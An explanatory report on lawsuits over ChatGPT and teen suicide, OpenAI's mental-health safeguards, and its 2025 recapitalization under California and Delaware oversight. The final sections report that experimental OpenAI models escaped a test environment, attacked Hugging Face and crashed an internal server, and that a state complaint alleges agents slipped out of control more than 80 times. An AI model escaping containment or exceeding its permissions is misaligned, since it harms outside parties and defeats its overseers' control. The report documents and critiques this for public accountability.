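Seven more plaintiffs or families sued in November 2025, and others followed. They asked the court to coordinate the cases so that one judge would manage them together. OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request for twelve cases in the Superior Court of California's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). He also paused them until a coordinating judge took over. Coordination avoids duplicate work and conflicting rulings, but it meant that the Raines, who had sued first, had to proceed at the pace of a much larger group.

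Six months later, in August 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman approved four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs in that group, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By December 2026 there was no public sign of a trial date, verdict or settlement in the Raine case.

Some suits have gone ahead elsewhere. In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss or pause a case over a man who killed his mother and then himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). He ruled that the state proceedings would not resolve all the claims in the federal case, so his decision is little evidence of whether OpenAI is liable.

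In a Florida case over a mass shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. If the Raines can prove that OpenAI's systems had detected the danger to their son, the company would find it harder to argue in their case that it could not have known.

Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that had helped file the original Raine complaint, brought a suit in October over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib (Tech Justice Law, 2026). The lawyers in the case say he had no history of mental health problems. If that is right, OpenAI could not point to earlier risk factors, as it does in the Raine case. The group expects the suit to join the coordinated proceeding.

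The states have taken a different approach. Florida's attorney general sued in June 2026 and asked the court to hold Altman personally liable. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight more suits, which *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) analyses together. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it was not. They also say the company collected children's data without proper consent and did too little to find out which users were children.

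A state that sues a company for deception generally has to show that the company misled the public. It doesn't have to prove why a particular person died, which is the hardest part of the Raines' case. OpenAI responds that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

### Safeguards that weaken over time

OpenAI began to change ChatGPT before any court had ruled. Earlier in August 2025, it had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes missed signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and had added reminders to take a break during long sessions. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day the Raines sued, admits that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade".

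In OpenAI's example, a user mentions suicidal intent. ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline at first, but after many messages it might give an answer that its training should have prevented. OpenAI gave no figures for how often this happened or how long a conversation had to be before it did. It also admitted that the classifiers meant to block harmful answers sometimes underestimated how severe the content was.

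Heavy use is a problem even if the safeguards don't degrade. At 300 messages a day, a safeguard that worked 99.9% of the time would still fail about once every three days. The admission fits the parents' account of their son's conversations, but it was a general statement about the product and cannot prove what happened in them. The headline of Psychiatric Times' *OpenAI Finally Admits ChatGPT Causes Psychiatric Harm* (2025) goes too far, because OpenAI admitted only that its safeguards could fail, not that ChatGPT had caused an illness or a death. The article doubts that the company's commitments were sincere, given its record of putting profit first.

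The same day, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published a study of how ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude respond to questions about suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the chatbots generally avoided giving specific instructions but were inconsistent on less extreme questions that could still lead to harm.

On 2 September OpenAI gave itself 120 days to make improvements. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), it promised parental controls within a month. It said GPT-5's router would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen.

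OpenAI's reason was that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and resist hostile prompts better. A teenager in despair is usually not trying to trick the model, so the evidence on hostile prompts is only partly relevant. The router must also detect the distress, and OpenAI had just admitted that its classifiers could misjudge severity.

### Teenagers' safety, freedom and privacy

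In September, the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into how chatbots from companies including Google, Meta and OpenAI affect children, and the Senate held a hearing on the dangers of chatbots.

On 16 September Altman (2025), in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, wrote that some of OpenAI's principles conflicted. He compared conversations with AI to those with a doctor or a lawyer and called their privacy extremely important. For teenagers, however, OpenAI would put safety ahead of privacy and freedom. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025), published the same day, describes how the company would estimate from the way people used ChatGPT whether they were under 18 and give those it judged to be minors a more restricted version.

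The parental controls came first, on 29 September. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) explains that either a parent or a teenager can invite the other to link accounts. Linking automatically reduces graphic content, viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay on the teenager's account. Only parents can turn these protections off. They can also set quiet hours and disable voice conversations, image generation or memory, one of the features the Raines blame for their son's dependence.

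When the system detects signs that a teenager may be considering self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the case. If they see acute distress, they alert the parents by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parents have opted out. OpenAI accepted there would be some false alarms. It was also working out when to contact emergency services if a life was in imminent danger and no parent could be reached. Five weeks earlier it had said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

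The alerts address one of the parents' main complaints, that OpenAI's systems detected danger and nobody acted. But they work only for families that have linked accounts. A teenager can decline the invitation, open another account or unlink later, although the parent is notified of the unlinking. Many parents may not know that their child confides in a chatbot. The teenagers most in need of help may be the least willing to link, and for someone with an abusive parent, an alert could make matters worse.

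Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, called the controls "a good starting point", useful mainly alongside family rules and conversation. His group had advised OpenAI on them, so his assessment was not independent. In *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, Vaishnavi J (2025), who advises companies on youth safety, treats such protection as a basic condition of doing business.

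Age prediction is meant to cover teenagers whose parents do nothing, but its weakness is that it can only estimate a user's age. OpenAI said it would apply the teenage settings whenever it was unsure. Parker (2025) pointed out in *ChatGPT for teens is coming. Here’s what to know* that some adults would therefore get the teenage version too.

As an invented example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 users are teenagers, and that the system recognises 90 of them but also mistakes 5% of the adults for minors. It would then restrict 135 accounts, 45 of which (a third) belong to adults, and ten teenagers would keep the adult version. OpenAI could catch more of those ten by restricting more of the doubtful cases, but it would also restrict more adults. An adult who wants the restrictions lifted has to give up some privacy to prove their age, and everyone else has to accept that OpenAI analyses their behaviour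 to estimate it.

### The October measurements and later protections

On 3 October OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model after consulting more than 170 mental health experts. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that responses falling short of the behaviour OpenAI wanted became 65% to 80% less common. An addendum to the GPT-5 system card compares the updated model with the 15 August version on new sets of test conversations, using language models to judge whether the answers broke OpenAI's policies.

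Among the three subjects tested, the gains were smallest for suicide, the subject of the Raine case. Adequate answers rose from 77% to 91% in conversations about suicide and from 50% to 97% in those about emotional dependency, according to The Decoder. For psychosis and mania, heise's *ChatGPT: OpenAI improves responses to sensitive questions* gives a rise from 27% to 92%. Inadequate answers therefore fell by 61% for suicide, to about one in eleven, by 94% for dependency and by 89% for psychosis and mania.

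Outside experts also reviewed more than 1,800 answers and found 39% to 52% fewer problematic ones from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. This was a smaller gain than the headline figure, even though GPT-4o was the older model. OpenAI said the new model was more than 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations. All these figures measure whether answers met a standard that OpenAI had helped to write, not what happened to the people who received them.

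ChatGPT has so many users that even a small failure rate can affect many people. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is about 490,000 people a week, based on the 700 million weekly users it had claimed in August.

OpenAI extended the protections in 2026. It began rolling out age prediction in January. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, describes new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. OpenAI also promised a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact, who would be notified if the user seemed to need support.

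Later that year OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which give the model relevant context from earlier messages so that it can recognise a risk that emerges gradually. They address the weakness OpenAI had admitted in August 2025, but they require the system to keep notes on users' moments of crisis. The summaries improved safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. They scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some will contain errors.

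## September: the attorneys general, Microsoft and OpenAI's corporate structure

While OpenAI was changing ChatGPT for teenagers, it was also asking two state attorneys general and Microsoft to accept a new corporate structure.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm to raise money. Investors could earn at most a fixed multiple of what they put in, which was 100 times for the earliest investors. Profits above those caps would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the whole enterprise.

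In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, said the plan would have made the nonprofit a separate philanthropy with no explicit role in AI safety. Fortune reported that more than 30 experts, nine of them former OpenAI employees, urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene.

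OpenAI dropped the planned separation in May 2025. OpenAI (2025) wrote in a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that the nonprofit would "remain in control of the OpenAI enterprise". The for-profit arm would still become a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, so the caps on investors' returns would disappear.

### Why the states and Microsoft had a say

A charity has no shareholders to sue its directors if they give away its assets, so state law gives the attorney general that role. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, even if they are incorporated elsewhere.

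The nonprofit's most valuable assets were its control of the for-profit arm and its claim to profits above the caps. If it gave up either for too little, the public would lose value that the law reserves for charitable purposes. Bonta and Jennings could go to court to prevent that, so OpenAI needed assurance that they would not object.

Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI in return for a share of its capped profits. The recapitalization would replace that claim with equity, and the two companies had to agree on the size of Microsoft's stake. Microsoft also received part of OpenAI's revenue and had a licence to use its technology. The licence excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board could decide when the company had achieved it, so the board could cut Microsoft off from the most valuable systems by declaring AGI.

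### The letter of 5 September

On 25 August, 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies about children's safety with chatbots. The Raines sued OpenAI the next day. Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, then met OpenAI's lawyers in Wilmington, Delaware, and wrote to its board on 5 September. They cited the suicide of a young Californian who had talked at length with ChatGPT, and a murder-suicide in Connecticut.

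"The recent deaths are unacceptable," the attorneys general wrote, as quoted in WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. They argued that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely, and said their offices would enforce this. *Too Much Chatter* (Singer, Stempson and colleagues, 2025) says the officials connected the deaths to the recapitalization, which they said "is subject to review" to protect the nonprofit's mission and beneficiaries. On this argument, a company founded to benefit humanity must first avoid harming people, so a dangerous product is evidence that the charity is failing in its purpose.

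Bonta and Jennings asked OpenAI for information about its safety measures and governance, and for immediate remedies where necessary. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, replied that the company was committed to addressing their concerns. OpenAI also pointed to its planned parental controls.

The review gave the two officials leverage that other states lacked. A consumer protection suit can take years, and the state must prove that the company broke the law. OpenAI wanted its new structure within months. In an interview later that month, Bonta acknowledged that the review gave OpenAI a reason besides user safety to change ChatGPT, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

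How much the pressure achieved is unclear. OpenAI had announced the parental controls three days before the letter, so the letter did not cause them, although Jennings had been reviewing the company's plans since October 2024. The October 2025 agreement with California has one sentence on the subject, a promise by OpenAI to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others". The promise sets no deadline or standard and names no safeguard, so the state would struggle to prove a breach unless OpenAI stopped taking such measures altogether.

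### The Microsoft memorandum and the promised stake

On 11 September OpenAI and Microsoft (2025) published the same three-sentence statement, which said they had signed a non-binding memorandum of understanding, were still working on a final contract, and remained committed to safety. It gave no figures for Microsoft's stake or revenue share and did not mention the licence or the AGI clause.

In a separate announcement that day, OpenAI said the nonprofit would receive shares worth more than $100 billion. *OpenAI and Microsoft Seem to Have Settled on a Deal* (Harvey, 2025) attributes that promise to the joint statement, which does not mention it.

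OpenAI had strong reasons to finish the negotiations quickly. Some of the investment it had been promised depended on a deal with Microsoft by the end of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Microsoft reach an understanding over ongoing contract negotiations*. OpenAI had also agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle.

The nonprofit's $100 billion stake was a fifth of the company at the $500 billion valuation investors were then using. If every share carried the same vote, other shareholders could easily outvote the nonprofit. Under OpenAI's plan, ordinary shares would determine how much of the company's value the nonprofit owned. A special class of shares, called Class N, would let it appoint and remove the corporation's directors whatever the size of its stake.

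Some critics thought this arrangement inadequate. In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen asked both attorneys general to reject the $100 billion plan. It argued that OpenAI had operated as a for-profit business since at least November 2023, whatever its formal structure. The San Francisco Foundation published a petition for California to transfer OpenAI's charitable assets to nonprofits with an independent board.

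### The recapitalization of October 2025

OpenAI completed the recapitalization on 28 October, after California and Delaware agreed not to object. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) put the value of that stake at $130 billion. Microsoft received 27%, and employees and other investors received the rest. The foundation also received rights to more shares if OpenAI's value rises far enough.

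The recapitalization made the nonprofit much richer in ordinary outcomes but gave investors most of the profits in extremely profitable ones, though the nonprofit's rights to extra shares would return some of that money. Suppose, for illustration, that investors put in $20 billion with an average cap of ten times their money, and OpenAI eventually pays out $1 trillion. Under the caps, investors would get $200 billion and the nonprofit $800 billion. With 26% of the shares, the nonprofit would get $260 billion. If OpenAI paid out only $200 billion, the nonprofit could get nothing under the caps but would get $52 billion from its shares.

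Under the final Microsoft agreement, an independent panel must now verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has achieved AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products run until 2032 and include systems developed after AGI. Its access to the confidential methods behind OpenAI's models ends in 2030 or when the panel verifies AGI, whichever comes first. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud provider and any rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware, while OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

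These terms also weakened the nonprofit, whose board could no longer decide on its own to exclude AGI from Microsoft's licence.

### The states' conditions

California set out its conditions in a signed agreement, the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and Delaware set out its conditions in a statement of no objection. The main terms are nearly identical.

The Safety and Security Committee, part of the nonprofit's board, can demand safeguards or stop a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. California also required a contract that gives the committee an effective right of approval over the corporation's safety and security actions. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the corporation's board, but he can attend its meetings and see the information its directors receive.

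Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance profit against the public purpose, but on safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". Not For Private Gain regarded this as the most important concession. The rule is difficult to enforce because the mission is so broad. A director who wants to release a risky model quickly can argue, without mentioning profit, that humanity will benefit sooner or that a less careful rival will otherwise get ahead. OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security", so outsiders don't know which decisions the rule covers.

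Both states receive 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a change to the corporation's mission or a reduction in its Class N rights. California also receives notice before either headquarters leaves the state. The notice gives the attorneys general time to go to court but no veto. California can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to examine such a change. OpenAI's senior staff must also be available to meet California's officials every quarter.

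### Whether the nonprofit kept real control

Jennings said the terms required "primacy for safety and security". In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said he had secured concessions that would protect the charitable assets and keep OpenAI in California. Their case is strong when the terms are compared with the December 2024 proposal, which would have left the nonprofit with no control. The nonprofit now appoints every director and can block a model.

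Critics instead compare the result with the original structure. Not For Private Gain called the recapitalization a major loss for the public, even though the nonprofit kept its authority over safety. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. That is a slight overstatement, since the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. But it reinstated him within days under pressure from staff and investors, which supports Weissman's broader point that legal control is of little use if the board cannot withstand the consequences of using it.

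The overlap between the two boards makes the problem worse. At first Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the corporation's board. Both states required a second within a year, and OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard from October 2026, the other nine of the foundation's 11 directors sit on both boards. They are supposed to supervise decisions they also make as directors of the corporation. The states' remedy is annual training on their separate duties, which the corporation's own compliance officer and outside lawyers provide.

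California also required most of the corporation's directors to be independent, but the board decides who qualifies. The scorecard lists a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman and another OpenAI director, Adam D'Angelo, held shares. Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026 run companies that are customers of OpenAI.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, also attacked the settlement. His lawyer, Marc Toberoff, called it "a hastily arranged deal" (Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025)). But Delaware's review had lasted more than a year and included an independent financial adviser. In April 2026 OpenAI asked both attorneys general to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior" (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026)).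 His lawsuit went to trial that spring, and the new structure was still in place in December.

### The conditions in practice

The trial produced the best public evidence that the safety committee uses its powers. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked OpenAI to delay models twice and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He said OpenAI had not resisted. He did not say which models these were or what had worried the committee, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee prevented a serious mistake.

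In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that experimental models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In its September review of the states' conditions, Not For Private Gain (2026) rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that only the mission may guide safety decisions. The coalition based the rating on OpenAI's conduct, including its decision to resume tests three days after agents had crashed an internal server. It did not know what the directors had considered, or whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes.

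The coalition also found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, had any staff of its own. The agreement obliges the corporation to provide reasonable support free of charge, so a lack of money would not be a good reason for having no staff. The foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The foundation gave away about $41 million that year.

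Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Bonta opened an investigation in September 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI soon after. In mid-November he sued the foundation and the corporation. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested dangerous models without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

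Bonta brought the suit under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to businesses whether or not a charity controls them, so he did not need the 2025 agreement to sue. The agreement should have given him earlier knowledge, because OpenAI had promised his office regular meetings and timely information about its operations. Yet he accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about and of answering his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. If he is right, California had to go to court for basic facts about OpenAI's safety despite a year of privileged access.
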